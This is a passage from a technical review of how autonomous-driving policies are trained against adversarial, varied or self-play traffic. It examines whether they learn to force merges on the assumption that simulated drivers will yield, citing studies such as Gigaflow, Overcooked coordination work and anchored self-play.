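All four attackers try to cause trouble for the ego vehicle. Zhang and colleagues illustrate CAT with a car that suddenly cuts in, and Mei and colleagues' attackers cut in aggressively, turn left across the ego vehicle's path or squeeze it from the side. A policy can learn from such attacks to keep its distance and brake early. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which also trains on adversarial versions of Waymo scenes, reports that its policy learned timely braking and well-judged lane changes in an emergency.

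A driver who doesn't yield does nothing unusual and keeps a steady speed in lane when the ego vehicle pulls in ahead. The policy has to learn not to pull in, which is a different skill from escaping an attack. If the attackers only cut in front of the ego vehicle, and every car behind it still follows IDM, forcing a merge earns as much reward as before. The policy could become very good at avoiding dangerous drivers and still make others brake.

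The kind of driver a policy meets depends on what the adversary's designers select or reward and on how the rest of the traffic behaves.

| Study | What makes a good attack | Does the attacker react during the episode? | Traffic for the comparison policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A likely path that hits the ego vehicle | No | Replay |
| Mei and colleagues | A collision-prone path that an expert could survive | No | Replay |
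| *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* | A path that lowers the ego vehicle's total reward | No | Replay |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Making the ego vehicle crash | Yes | IDM and MOBIL |

The last column shows why the first three studies provide only limited evidence about exploits. Adversarial training made their policies better drivers, but it could not have stopped them from relying on others to yield, because they had no opportunity to learn that habit among replayed cars, which do not react.

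One of ADV-0's tests, which ran high-risk scenes from the Waymo recordings with and without reactive traffic, fits this reading. With reactive traffic, the replay-trained policies had near misses in 90% of scenes and the ADV-0 policies in 63%. Without it, the figures were 85% and 61%. Adversarial training helped considerably in both conditions. Policies that relied on other drivers yielding would have done worse without reactive traffic, but neither group did.

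In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) started with a policy trained among cars controlled by IDM and MOBIL on a highway in highway-env, then trained an adversary against it. The adversary earned 1 point if only the ego vehicle crashed and half a point if both cars did, and lost 1 point if it crashed alone. They then trained a new policy against the adversary. In 100 test runs among adversarial cars, the new policy earned more reward and lasted longer than the original.

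This is the right starting point for studying exploits, but the study reports neither collision rates nor distance covered. Reward is a poor substitute, especially since the policy could earn up to 0.8 points per step for speed and lane choice and lost only 1 point for a crash. *Adv-BMT* (2025), another study of adversarial training, shows that a policy can earn high reward and still crash often. Among the older methods it tested, training on STRIVE's attacks produced the highest reward in dangerous scenes, but that policy still collided in 29% of them. Srinivasan and colleagues' adversary is also an attacker, so even a large fall in crashes would not show that the new policy had stopped forcing its way into gaps.

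CAT's scoring rule could in principle produce a driver who does not yield. If the ego vehicle had pulled in closely ahead of the opponent in its last five drives, an ordinary path at constant speed would hit it every time. That path would also be among the most probable of the 32, so the program would select it. The opponent would then keep going, and the policy would be penalised for the merge. This could happen only if the chosen opponent were the car behind and the policy already forced merges, as one trained among IDM cars might.

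## What does training against a varied population of drivers achieve?

Worst-case training lets one rare kind of driver decide how a policy behaves. A developer can instead train the policy to do well on average across a population of drivers:

max over π of E[ *J*(π, *d*) ], with *d* ~ *P*

As before, π is the driving policy and *J* is its expected reward with driver *d*. *P* is the mix of driver types in the simulated traffic, and E is the average over that mix. The simulator picks new drivers from *P* for each episode, and the policy usually cannot observe their types.

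### How few stubborn drivers it takes

In the earlier example, with 1 point for taking a gap and a 200-point crash penalty, forcing no longer raised the policy's expected score once about 0.5% of followers failed to brake. The same threshold applies when a few drivers never yield and the rest always do, as long as the policy cannot tell them apart.

A very small share of stubborn drivers is therefore enough to make blind forcing a losing strategy, and the policy can still merge where it does not need another driver to yield. Unlike in worst-case training, however, the size of that share matters. If only 0.1% of drivers never yield, forcing is still worthwhile for the policy, and it will accept one crash in every thousand attempts.

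The share of drivers who react late also affects what the policy learns. In the earlier cut-in, the ego vehicle needed a gap of 7.1 metres if the driver behind took one second to respond and 12.1 metres if the driver took two. A policy with the same rewards would wait for the longer gap if 2% of the population took two seconds and everyone else took one, but it would accept the shorter gap if only 0.2% took two seconds.

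The policy also gets little practice with rare drivers. A developer can make them ten times as common in training, but the policy will then be more cautious than real traffic justifies unless the developer also cuts the crash penalty to about a tenth of its original value.

### Variety that makes no difference

The easiest way to vary IDM drivers is to change their settings. Morton and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Simultaneous Policy Learning and Latent State Inference for Imitating Driver Behavior*, created four classes of driver this way to test whether a neural network could learn to distinguish driving styles without labels, and found that it largely could. The last column of the table applies the IDM formula to a slow cut-in, in which the ego vehicle, travelling at 8 m/s, enters 5 metres ahead of a follower travelling at 10 m/s.

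| Driver | Desired speed | Time gap | Standstill distance | Maximum acceleration | Comfortable braking | Braking in the cut-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 10 m/s | 1.75 s | 5 m | 1 m/s² | 1 m/s² | 42 m/s² |
| Aggressive | 30 m/s | 0.25 s | 1 m | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 1.1 m/s² |
| Tailgater | 15 m/s | 0.25 s | 1 m | 1 m/s² | 1 m/s² | 6.5 m/s² |
| Speeder | 30 m/s | 1.75 s | 5 m | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 115 m/s² |

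The follower needs to brake at only 0.4 m/s² to avoid a crash. Like the timid, normal and aggressive IDM drivers described earlier, all four drivers brake immediately and harder than necessary. A policy trained among them would adapt to a wide range of speeds and following distances, but it would also learn that every driver makes room.

Varying the lane-change settings is more useful. *B-GAP* (Mavrogiannis, Chandra and Manocha, 2020) used conservative and aggressive drivers in highway-env, with different IDM and MOBIL settings for each. The aggressive drivers will change lane even if the car behind has to brake at up to 9 m/s², compared with 3 m/s² for the conservative ones. With the parameters of the earlier MOBIL example, an aggressive driver doing 20 m/s can pull out 30 metres ahead of an ego vehicle doing 25 m/s, while a conservative driver would need 48 metres. The policy therefore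 gets more practice in responding to cut-ins.

Its own cut-ins remain safe, however, because the formula gives about 67 m/s² of braking for both types in the 12-metre example.

Mavrogiannis and colleagues report that their policy collided significantly less often than one trained among highway-env's identical default drivers. They tested both policies in seven mixes of two driver types, which only their own policy had encountered in training. The result shows that a policy does better among familiar drivers, but not how either would perform with a third type.

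Newer methods can have the same gap. *MAPLE* (2026) describes a reward that encourages simulated drivers to differ in acceleration, lane position, the timing of lane changes and several other measures. It aims for differences that are safe and follow the rules, which would tend to exclude the drivers who fail to brake.

### Drivers who may not make room

In *Learning to Navigate Intersections with Unsupervised Driver Trait Inference*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2021) built a population that does contain such drivers. The ego vehicle has to turn across one lane of traffic and merge into another at a junction without signals. If it moves in front of another car, a conservative driver yields, but an aggressive one ignores it and hits it.

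In traffic that mixes driver types, a policy cannot succeed by always going, and waiting for an empty road may take too long. Liu and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate each driver's type from recent movements and gave the estimates to the driving policy. In tests on three mixes of drivers, with 500 cases each, the policy's success rate was on average within about 2% of the rate for a policy that knew the true types. The test drivers were of the same two types as the training drivers. In one successful run, the ego vehicle waited for a conservative driver before crossing each lane.

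Drivers can also differ by degrees. Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, gave every driver on the main road a cooperation level *c* between 0 and 1. The driver compares the time the merging car needs to reach the merge point with the time they need themselves, and starts to make room if

merging car's time < *c* × driver's own time

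If the merging car is 3 seconds from the merge point and the driver is 4 seconds from it, a driver with *c* = 1 makes room, but one with *c* = 0.5 does not. A driver with *c* = 0 ignores the merging car until it passes the merge point, then brakes for it as any IDM car would. The drivers therefore differ in how early they yield, but they all brake once the merging car is in the lane. Crashes still happen because the gaps can be shorter than 2 metres.

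In 1,000 tests in dense traffic, a policy that saw only positions and speeds crashed about 2% of the time. Policies that also received the other drivers' true cooperation levels, or a running estimate of them, crashed about 0.6% of the time. That is roughly 20 crashes against 6, so the extra information probably helped.

The reward in this study would have favored forcing a gap even at a considerable risk of a crash. The policy gained 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 1 for a crash, with a discount factor of 0.95 per half-second step, so a merge five seconds later was worth only about 0.6 points. If that later merge was certain and safe, forcing a gap immediately still had a higher expected reward as long as the chance of a crash was below 20%. A population with 0.5% stubborn drivers would have had no effect on such a policy.

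Saxena, Bae and colleagues trained a policy among simulated drivers who cooperate at random (*Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). When the ego vehicle edges into a driver's field of view, the driver decides every 0.2 seconds whether to slow down, with a fixed probability of doing so. The policy learned to probe the next lane repeatedly until it found room.

A policy could exploit this driver model by persisting. Because each decision is independent of the previous ones, even a driver with a 10% probability of slowing does so at least once in 93% of five-second attempts, whereas a real driver who has decided not to let someone in may go on refusing. Every simulated driver also slows once the ego vehicle is directly in front, whatever their cooperation level.

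Saxena and colleagues' policy completed 90% of lane changes among cooperative drivers and 87% among aggressive ones. When half the cars also stopped and started at random, the figures were 85.5% and 80%. They conclude that the mix of drivers does not affect their policy, but the aggressive drivers may not have been stubborn enough to affect it much.

*Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (Isele, 2019) uses simulated drivers that can resist the ego vehicle. Each driver has two random thresholds for how far the ego vehicle has moved sideways. The driver speeds up to block the gap after the first threshold and gives way after the second. Depending on the thresholds, a driver may ignore the ego vehicle, block it, yield, or block it and then yield. But a policy could still learn to push harder against drivers that always yield eventually, so a training population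 would also need some that never do.

### Mistaking a distracted driver for a cooperative one

When drivers differ, a policy can earn more by predicting which ones will yield. In the break-even example with 0.5% stubborn drivers, forcing every gap earns nothing on average, but a policy that recognised the stubborn drivers perfectly would force the other 99.5% of gaps and earn almost a full point each time. Training against a varied population therefore rewards a policy for detecting signs of cooperation, and the policy can learn to rely on signs that are reliable only in the simulator.

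Suppose that 2% of drivers are looking at a phone. When the ego vehicle edges towards their lane, 60% of the attentive drivers slow down to make room. 30% of the distracted drivers are also slowing down, but for unrelated reasons, and they will not react if the ego vehicle pulls in. About 1% of the drivers who slow down are therefore distracted. A policy that merges only in front of drivers who slow down halves its risk of merging in front of a distracted one, but 1% is still twice the break-even share. If the training population contains no distracted drivers, slowing down always means that the driver is making room, so the policy has no reason to wait for a better signal.

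The estimator Bouton and colleagues used in 2019 could make this mistake. It allows for only two types of driver, fully cooperative and not cooperative at all, and compares a driver's actual movement with what each type would have done. A driver who slows down for a reason that neither type includes will tend to look cooperative.

Liu and colleagues' network uses different cues, each car's progress and its distance to the car in front. It learned from about 696,000 simulated trajectories recorded without the ego vehicle. A simple classifier could identify the driver's type from the network's output with 98% accuracy, because the conservative drivers also drove more slowly and kept a longer gap (0.5 to 0.7 metres, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 for the aggressive ones). These cues may be less reliable on a real road, where a driver who follows closely may still let others in and one who has dropped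 back may be distracted by a message.

Even a few errors in identifying driver types can hurt a policy's performance if it did not encounter such errors in training. Liu and colleagues also tested an earlier method, in which the policy trains with the true driver types and receives a classifier's guesses only when tested. The classifier was 96% accurate, but the policy succeeded much less often with its guesses than with the true types. Training with the imperfect estimates, as Liu and colleagues did, teaches the policy how much to rely on them, but only for the kinds of error that occur in the simulator.

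Isele's planner limits the consequences of misjudging another driver. It starts with a 50% estimate that the driver will yield and updates this as the driver responds, but it considers only manoeuvres that let the ego vehicle return to its own lane if a driver who seemed cooperative doesn't yield. Isele chose to search through possible moves instead of using reinforcement learning, partly because policies learned from such interactions tend to "stereotype" to the behaviour of their training opponents.

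### Varied partners in a cooking game

Some of the best evidence on varied partners, including tests with people, comes from a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two players cook and deliver soup in a small shared kitchen, and both receive the same reward for each delivery.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) found that agents trained with copies of themselves played very well together but much worse with a model of a human player. Training a population of agents together did not solve this. In a ring-shaped kitchen, both kinds of agent acted as if everyone would move in the same direction. When a person came the other way, the agent kept bumping into them until they moved aside. A driving policy might similarly force its way through.

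In a study with 60 people, an agent trained with a model fitted to human play outscored the other two agents in three of the five kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an agent to cooperate with people without using recordings of people. They first trained 32 agents separately, each with copies of itself, and saved three versions of each: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. They then froze all 96 versions and trained a new agent to play with them. The new agent had to learn to adapt because its partners no longer changed. In tests with 114 human participants, it scored higher than agents trained by the other methods, including one that used a model of human play, and the participants preferred it as a partner.

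The researchers also changed the set of partners to see which kind of variety mattered. The table shows average deliveries per game with a model of a human player and with an untrained partner that acts more or less at random.

| Training partners | With the human model | With an untrained partner |
|---|---|---|
| 32 agents, three versions of each | 10.6 | 8.6 |
| The same, with varied network designs | 9.9 | 8.4 |
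| 32 fully trained agents only | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| 32 fully trained agents with varied network designs | 7.0 | 3.2 |

Removing the less skilled versions cut deliveries with the human model by more than half. Having fewer partners could explain part of the loss, but the last two rows both have 32 partners, and the more varied set did better. The agents evidently needed practice with partners who play badly. The closest equivalent in traffic would be drivers who react late or fail to notice the ego vehicle.

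Training with partners of widely varying skill is still not enough if they all want the same thing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of an agent, trained by Strouse and colleagues' method, that ignored a person's preference for making tomato soup and spoiled the soup by adding onions. The researchers argue that the training partners must cover people's preferences, including ones that lower the score. For a traffic simulator, an obvious candidate is a driver who closes a gap out of irritation, at some risk to themselves.

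In traffic, as in the shared-reward game *Overcooked*, one participant's mistake can hurt everyone involved. Carroll and colleagues point out that in a purely competitive game, an opponent's mistake can only help a player who has prepared for the best possible opponent, whereas in a game with shared rewards, a partner's mistake hurts both players. A driving policy that expects other drivers to be competent is therefore at risk when one of them fails to brake.

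Players in *Overcooked* have no reason to exploit each other, because they lose the same deliveries. Training with varied partners therefore makes an agent more accommodating. A driving policy usually loses nothing when another driver has to brake, so the same training may make it better at finding drivers it can force to yield. Mistakes in *Overcooked* are also frequent and do little harm, so an agent learns from them quickly, while a driver's dangerous lapse might occur once in hundreds of merges. Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game could require an unrealistically large set of partners.

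### More drivers or a wider range

Few driving studies have tested how the benefits grow with the population. Rahmani and colleagues note that research on reinforcement learning for mixed traffic has focused more on controlling the ego vehicle than on generating diverse drivers around it.

Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues made the clearest attempt to train against a varied population of drivers in *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2020). They first trained a merging policy, called level 1, among rule-based (level-0) drivers whose chance of yielding varied from 0 to 1. They then trained a level-2 policy to stay in its lane among level-0 and level-1 drivers, a level-3 policy to merge among all the lower levels, and so on up to level 5.

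Each policy drove in 500 simulations against every level of traffic. All three merging policies succeeded more than 90% of the time. The level 3 and level 5 policies did better than the level 1 policy in the more varied traffic, which for the level 3 policy included driver types absent from its training. The level 5 policy improved little on the level 3 policy, and every policy still crashed in more than 2% of simulations.

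This suggests that a wider range of drivers helps up to a point. But each merging policy started from the weights of the previous one, so level 3 had also trained more than level 1. A fair comparison would give level 1 the same extra training among its original drivers. The added drivers were also policies that lose reward when they crash, so they did not increase the share of drivers who fail to brake.

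*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* proposes a way to generate useful variety automatically. In each training episode, half the cars earn extra reward for making their three nearest neighbours less certain what to do. The program measures uncertainty by running a car's network five times with random parts switched off and comparing the outputs. Other ways of adding variety, such as randomising the reward weights, made the policy drive worse, which the researchers call a "diversity tax".

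In nuPlan tests among replayed cars, the resulting policy reached its goal in 99.2% of scenes, compared with 98.3% for ordinary self-play. Collision rates were almost the same, at 9.5% for the policy and 9.6% for self-play. The paper also reports an overall score of 99.1% for reaching the goal without a collision, which is impossible if 9.5% of runs contain one. The test used new places and recordings, but no new kinds of reactive driver.

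Distelzweig and colleagues' May 2026 benchmark tests each planner in eight kinds of traffic, including IDM cars, SMART cars, replayed cars, and aggressive, normal and cautious drivers, both separately and mixed. A planner scores zero for a scene if it fails to reach its goal, leaves the road or causes a collision.

All five planners in the main comparison scored lower among cautious drivers than among aggressive ones. In the harder set of scenes, the rule-based planner PDM scored 34 among aggressive drivers, 30 among normal drivers and 17 among cautious ones. Slow cars may have kept PDM from reaching its goal. A developer therefore cannot assume that adding "aggressive" drivers will make training harder, or that the label shows whether they will brake for a cut-in.

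None of the five planners had trained against the full mixture, so the comparison does not measure the benefit of a varied population. Researchers could use the benchmark to measure it by training one policy against several of the driver types and another against IDM alone, for the same amount of time, then testing both on a type that was in neither policy's training.

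## Does self-play prevent overfitting to a fixed driver model?

When a policy forces its way in front of an IDM car, the IDM car loses time, but its formula stays the same, so it will brake for the next forced merge too. In self-play, a copy of the policy drives the car behind and receives its own reward. If forced merges keep delaying that car or making its ride less comfortable, training adjusts the network to reduce these effects, for example by closing the gap sooner. The same network then has to merge in front of a driver that yields less readily. *TerraZero* (2026), which applies self-play to driving without human demonstrations, calls this an automatic curriculum because the traffic improves along with the policy.

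### When refusing to yield pays

A copy of the policy learns to refuse to yield only if refusing earns more than yielding. The table shows what one car earns when two reach a merge together, with the same rewards as in the earlier break-even example.

| | The other car yields | The other car goes |
|---|---|---|
| This car goes | +1 | −200 |
| This car yields | 0 | 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per driver, in which no driver can earn more by changing only their own. One equilibrium here is for the car on the ramp always to go and the car on the main road always to yield. The yielding driver earns nothing but would lose 200 points by going. The reverse arrangement is also an equilibrium. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each car goes with a probability of 1/201, or about 0.5%, and going earns nothing on average.

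Self-play could settle on any of these. If the copies adopt the rule that the ramp car goes first, forcing a merge works as reliably as it does among IDM cars, and no copy has a reason to change. A driver on the main road may benefit from closing the gap before the ramp car enters, as NVIDIA's PredictionNet-RL learned to do. But once the ramp car is in the lane, any driver penalized for crashing does better to brake.

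In two-player zero-sum games such as chess and Go, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain result against any opponent. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* points out that most successes of self-play come from such games, whereas driving is probably not one. Drivers do well together if they all keep left or all keep right, but a mixture of the two would crash.

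Copies also react faster than people. In the earlier cut-in, with a closing speed of 5 m/s, the ego vehicle needed a gap of 7.1 metres if the person behind took one second to respond. A copy in the Tartu simulator that Sisask and colleagues used can brake at 4 m/s² and decides ten times a second, so it would avoid the crash with a gap of 3.1 metres, or 3.6 if it reacted one step late. A policy trained only among such copies has no more reason to leave room for a slow human reaction than one trained among IDM cars.

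### Merging among earlier versions of the policy

Tang's early driving study, *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play* (2020), showed both the problem with IDM traffic and the benefit of changing it. It simulated a "zipper" merge, where drivers in the left lane want to move right and those in the right lane want to move left. Tang warns that if IDM cars always yield to a merging vehicle, a policy will learn to exploit them by being "ultra aggressive".

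Training had three stages. The stage 1 policy trained only among IDM cars, some of which could change lane when there was a safe gap. The stage 2 policy trained among IDM cars, stage 1 policies and copies of itself, and stage 3 added the finished stage 2 policy to that traffic. The table shows how often each policy reached its destination in 250 trials, with its collision rate in brackets.

| Policy | Among IDM cars only | Among IDM cars and stage 1 policies, half each |
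|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 94.8% (4.0%) | 77.2% (12.4%) |
| Stage 2 | 96.0% (3.6%) | 91.2% (4.4%) |
| Stage 3 | 93.2% (6.0%) | 94.8% (4.8%) |

The stage 1 policy's collisions tripled when copies of itself replaced half the IDM cars. The later policies collided about as often in this mixed traffic as among IDM cars, so the mixed traffic was not simply harder. The stage 1 policy had probably learned to expect other cars to give way, and its copies expected the same, but the study does not record which car entered the other's path. Slightly more than half of the fall in the success rate came from failures other than collisions, such as leaving the road.

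The later policies had already trained with stage 1 drivers, so their better results do not show that self-play prepares a policy for drivers it has not trained with. The study's best figure, a 98.2% success rate for stage 3, does not show this either, because 40% of the traffic in that test was copies of the stage 3 policy and the rest was other drivers it had trained with.

The reward could also encourage forcing. A successful merge earned 100 points and a crash lost 500. Counting only those two terms, a policy that would otherwise miss its merge should go ahead whenever the chance of a crash is below 100/600, or about 17%.

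### Gigaflow's careless and blind drivers

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, an Apple system that covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. One network controls every car, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 in each simulated world. To stop them behaving alike, the program gives each one its own random reward weights at the start of an episode. Reaching a goal earns 1 point. A crash subtracts between 0 and 3 points, depending on the driver, plus 0.1 for every m/s of speed. Each driver receives its own weights as an input but not those of others, so it cannot tell how large the crash penalty is for the car behind.

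The researchers also wanted a driver that "does not require cooperation of other traffic participants to ensure safety", so they temporarily blinded up to 5% of drivers to other vehicles and had up to 10% brake sharply at random moments. The other drivers' observations don't show which cars are affected. The blind drivers address the weakness described above, because a blind copy will not brake for a forced merge even though braking would earn it more reward.

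A rough calculation suggests that these blind drivers could be common enough to matter. For the most careful type of driver, a crash at 20 m/s carries a 5-point penalty, while reaching a goal five seconds sooner is worth about 0.03 points, counting the discount on later rewards and a small bonus for keeping moving. Forcing a gap to save five seconds would therefore increase the expected reward only if fewer than about 0.6% of followers failed to brake. If 5% of drivers were blind a fifth of the time, 1% of followers would fail, which is above that threshold. The paper does not report how long the blind spells last. It tests removing the random rewards and the noise in the cars' movement, but not removing the blind drivers, so their contribution is unknown.

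The researchers tested the finished policy on three benchmarks without further training. It scored 93.8 on nuPlan's Val14 scenes, compared with 92.2 for the best earlier planner. In Waymax it collided in 0.43% of scenes, compared with 4.59% for a policy that imitated recorded drivers and 6.50% for the policy Fu and colleagues trained among IDM cars. It also beat the best earlier results in CARLA, although it had trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps, so only the traffic and scenarios were new.

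Gigaflow thus did better among IDM cars than a policy that had trained with them, which is good evidence that it did not need to fit that driver model. But the other vehicles in all three benchmarks followed rules, which were IDM in nuPlan and Waymax and different ones in CARLA. The paper's abstract says the tests on recorded scenes took place "amidst human drivers", but the recordings supplied only the starting positions and, in Waymax, the paths. A policy that forced its way into lanes could still have scored well.

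In one scripted scene that tests yielding more directly, the policy turned left across an oncoming car's path when that car gave way, and waited when it kept going at constant speed. Waiting is the right response to a driver who does not yield, but this is one example, and the oncoming car's intention was visible before the turn.

In Gigaflow's best-known result, cars drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, meaning collisions or departures from the road. All the traffic was copies of the policy with cautious reward weights. For this test, the researchers also removed the noise in the cars' movement, let each driver decide 15 times a second instead of about three, and made each car appear slightly larger than it was. For reference, they mention that US drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but those drivers share the road with people who are tired,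 drunk or looking at their phones. Gigaflow's careful copies met only one another, so the result shows that the policy is very good at cooperating with itself.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did all this work in simulation, and they write that researchers need methods for transferring the policy to real cars before making any claims about the physical world.

### Who goes first in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues, who set out to build a similar system for real traffic in Tartu, tested one policy by having it drive both cars in 63 conflicts. One car approached on a main road and the other on a side road with a stop line, and they would have collided if both had kept a constant speed. There were no collisions, but the car on the side road, which should have given way, yielded in only 41% of cases. The car on the main road yielded in the other 59%.

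When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, the outcome changed in one of 63 cases. The copies had evidently found some other way to decide who goes first, perhaps from small differences in position and speed. This is unsurprising, because the reward doesn't penalize ignoring a stop line, so any rule that prevents crashes would work as long as both cars follow it.

A person on the main road would expect the other car to wait. In 37 of the 63 conflicts, the copy on the side road went first, and its safety depended on the main-road driver making room. The copy might have stopped if that driver had kept going, but the study did not test it against a main-road driver who would not yield.

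In CARLA, the policy drove among cars that it had not trained with and that follow fixed rules. Sisask and colleagues watched 117 recordings in which it broke the rule at a stop sign. In 62% of them, there was no other car nearby that the policy needed to interact with. In 24%, it stopped for another car but in the wrong place, and in the remaining 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The policy also got stuck when it pulled out to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming car. Both cars braked, and then neither did anything to resolve the standoff.

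In Waymax, the other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The researchers reviewed 56 failures, and in about six (11%), the ego vehicle had entered another car's lane and that car had hit it from the side or from behind. These are forcing manoeuvres that went wrong despite IDM's hard braking. Six cases are too few to estimate how common such failures are, and the count excludes manoeuvres where the IDM car braked in time.

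Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on the cooperation of other vehicles. Their training data support this. Like Gigaflow, their simulator gives drivers random crash penalties, so some lose little reward by crashing. The tenth of drivers with the lowest penalties were involved in 49% of collisions, although only 19% of random pairs would include one of them. The other driver's penalty made little difference. If drivers with high penalties had learned to protect themselves from those with low ones, a high penalty should have reduced collisions more.

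In Waymax, Gigaflow's policy collided about a fifth as often as the better of the two Tartu policies. The Tartu study describes no blind drivers, and their absence may partly explain the difference, but its networks were also about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on far less driving.

### Pulling self-play towards human driving

Designers can try to prevent unfamiliar conventions by adding a reward for every rule they want the policy to follow, but they would have to think of all the rules. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (June 2026) uses recordings instead. The researchers first trained an anchor policy to imitate human drivers by behaviour cloning, and then froze it. Next they trained a new policy by self-play, with 1 point for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, while penalising it for departing from the anchor:

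total loss = reinforcement learning loss + 0.075 × average of *K*

*K* = Σ μ(action) × ln[ μ(action) / π(action) ]

Here μ(action) is the probability the anchor assigns to an action in the current situation, and π(action) is the probability the new policy assigns to it. The sum is over all possible actions, and the average is over the situations the new policy encounters in self-play. *K* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Training reduces the total loss, so a larger *K* pulls the policy more strongly towards the anchor.

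Suppose the anchor waits at a junction 90% of the time and otherwise goes. If the new policy waits half the time, *K* is 0.37, and if it waits only 1% of the time, *K* is 3.8. The penalty therefore strongly discourages a policy from dropping something that people usually do. It discourages added behavior less. If the anchor always waited and the new policy forced its way through 20% of the time, *K* would be only 0.22, and a large enough gain in reward could outweigh that penalty.

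The human data came from expert drivers driving Waymo's cars. Thirty minutes of it is 200 nine-second scenes, whereas the self-play covered about 63 years of driving. The next table shows at-fault collision rates for plain self-play, self-play with anchors trained on different amounts of data, and SMART, the imitation model described earlier, which was trained on the full Waymo dataset. The hard scenes are those where the ego vehicle's recorded path crosses other paths most often.

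| Policy | Replay, 10,000 scenes | Replay, 200 hard scenes | IDM, 200 hard scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 2.1% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Anchor from 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Anchor from 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Anchor from 3 hours | 0.6% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Anchor from 30 hours | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| SMART, full dataset | 1.6% | 2.7% | Not reported |

In ordinary replayed scenes, 30 minutes of human data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data made little further difference. The policy got its human habits from the anchor trained on those 30 minutes, but most of its skill came from self-play. On its own, the anchor reached its goal without a collision or leaving the road in only 37% of replayed scenes, compared with 97% for the policy.

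The advantage over SMART in avoiding collisions nearly disappears in the hard scenes. But SMART reached its goal cleanly in only 43% of those scenes, compared with 93% for the policy with the 30-minute anchor.

The IDM results are less clear. Every anchored policy collided less often than plain self-play, but the three-hour version only slightly less often (3.6% compared with 3.8%). The researchers ran each of the 200 scenes ten times and calculated standard errors of 0.3 to 0.4 points as if the ten runs were independent. The true uncertainty is probably larger, so the order of the anchored policies may well be due to chance.

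These figures are also a cross-play test of plain self-play, which had trained with neither IDM nor replayed cars. Counting every contact, it collided in 7.6% of the hard scenes with IDM traffic and 8.7% with replayed traffic. Switching from IDM to replayed traffic almost quadrupled the collision rate of the policies that Fu and colleagues trained among IDM cars. The scenes and simulators differ, but the large contrast supports the view that self-play avoids the dependence on IDM that training among IDM cars creates.

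Policies trained only against replayed cars specialised in the opposite way. Their at-fault rate among replayed cars was 0.2% to 0.3%, lower than any self-play policy's, but it rose to between 0.8% and 1.2% when copies of the policy drove the other cars.

### What replay leaves open about yielding

Replayed cars do not react to the policy, so a low collision rate among them shows only that the policy can avoid unresponsive cars. It does not show whether real drivers would have accepted the policy's merges, or whether the policy would act as though a driver were yielding when the driver only seemed to be slowing down for it.

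The at-fault rate also leaves out crashes in which another car hits the ego vehicle from behind. Contacts outside the at-fault count occurred in about 1.3% of ordinary scenes with the 30-minute anchor and 0.6% with plain self-play. The anchored policy may have been hit more often because it drove more slowly, taking an average of 64 steps to finish an episode compared with 38 for plain self-play. Cut-ins could also have caused some of these crashes, but the published figures do not separate them from rear-end crashes.

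The researchers' videos suggest that cut-ins are not the main cause. They report that the anchored policies keep longer following distances, avoid cutting in and yield at junctions, while plain self-play threads through narrow gaps. This is the study's most relevant evidence for forcing, but the researchers describe only selected videos and give no counts. The anchored policy's at-fault collisions were also milder, with 2% changing the ego vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph (6.7 m/s), compared with 23% for plain self-play.

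*TerraZero* criticises an earlier method of this kind for tying behaviour to the recordings, when self-play could explore freely beyond them. That tie is useful if the aim is to stop a policy from forcing its way into gaps that people would leave alone. But half an hour of recorded driving may contain no very close cut-ins. In those situations the anchor's output is only a guess at what a person would do, and the policy follows it. Possible improvements suggested in the anchored-policy paper include adding blind drivers like Gigaflow's, training with drivers who do not respond to the ego vehicle, and using the anchor to drive some of the other cars.

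### Equilibrium drivers and drivers who never brake

Ordinary self-play is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Yan and Liu (2026), in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, look for conditions under which it will. They use a potential function, a single score for all the traffic. Whenever one driver changes policy, that driver's expected reward and the score change by the same amount. Training can then improve this shared score, and under certain assumptions it converges to a Nash equilibrium.

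Yan and Liu prove that such a function exists if two conditions hold. Each car's movement must depend only on its own controls, and each driver's reward must contain only terms that depend on the driver's own speed and comfort or terms that apply equally to both cars in a pair, such as a penalty for near-collisions. This kind of reward penalizes the merging car for endangering the car behind, which reduces the gain from forcing its way in.

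A single network was trained to drive a car on a ramp and the eight cars in the lane that car had to join. For comparison, a second policy was trained with the same reward to drive only the ramp car, among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The next table shows the number of collisions in 500 merges, averaged over five training runs.

| Drivers in the main lane | Equilibrium policy | Policy trained among IDM cars |
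|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium policy | 0 | 0 |
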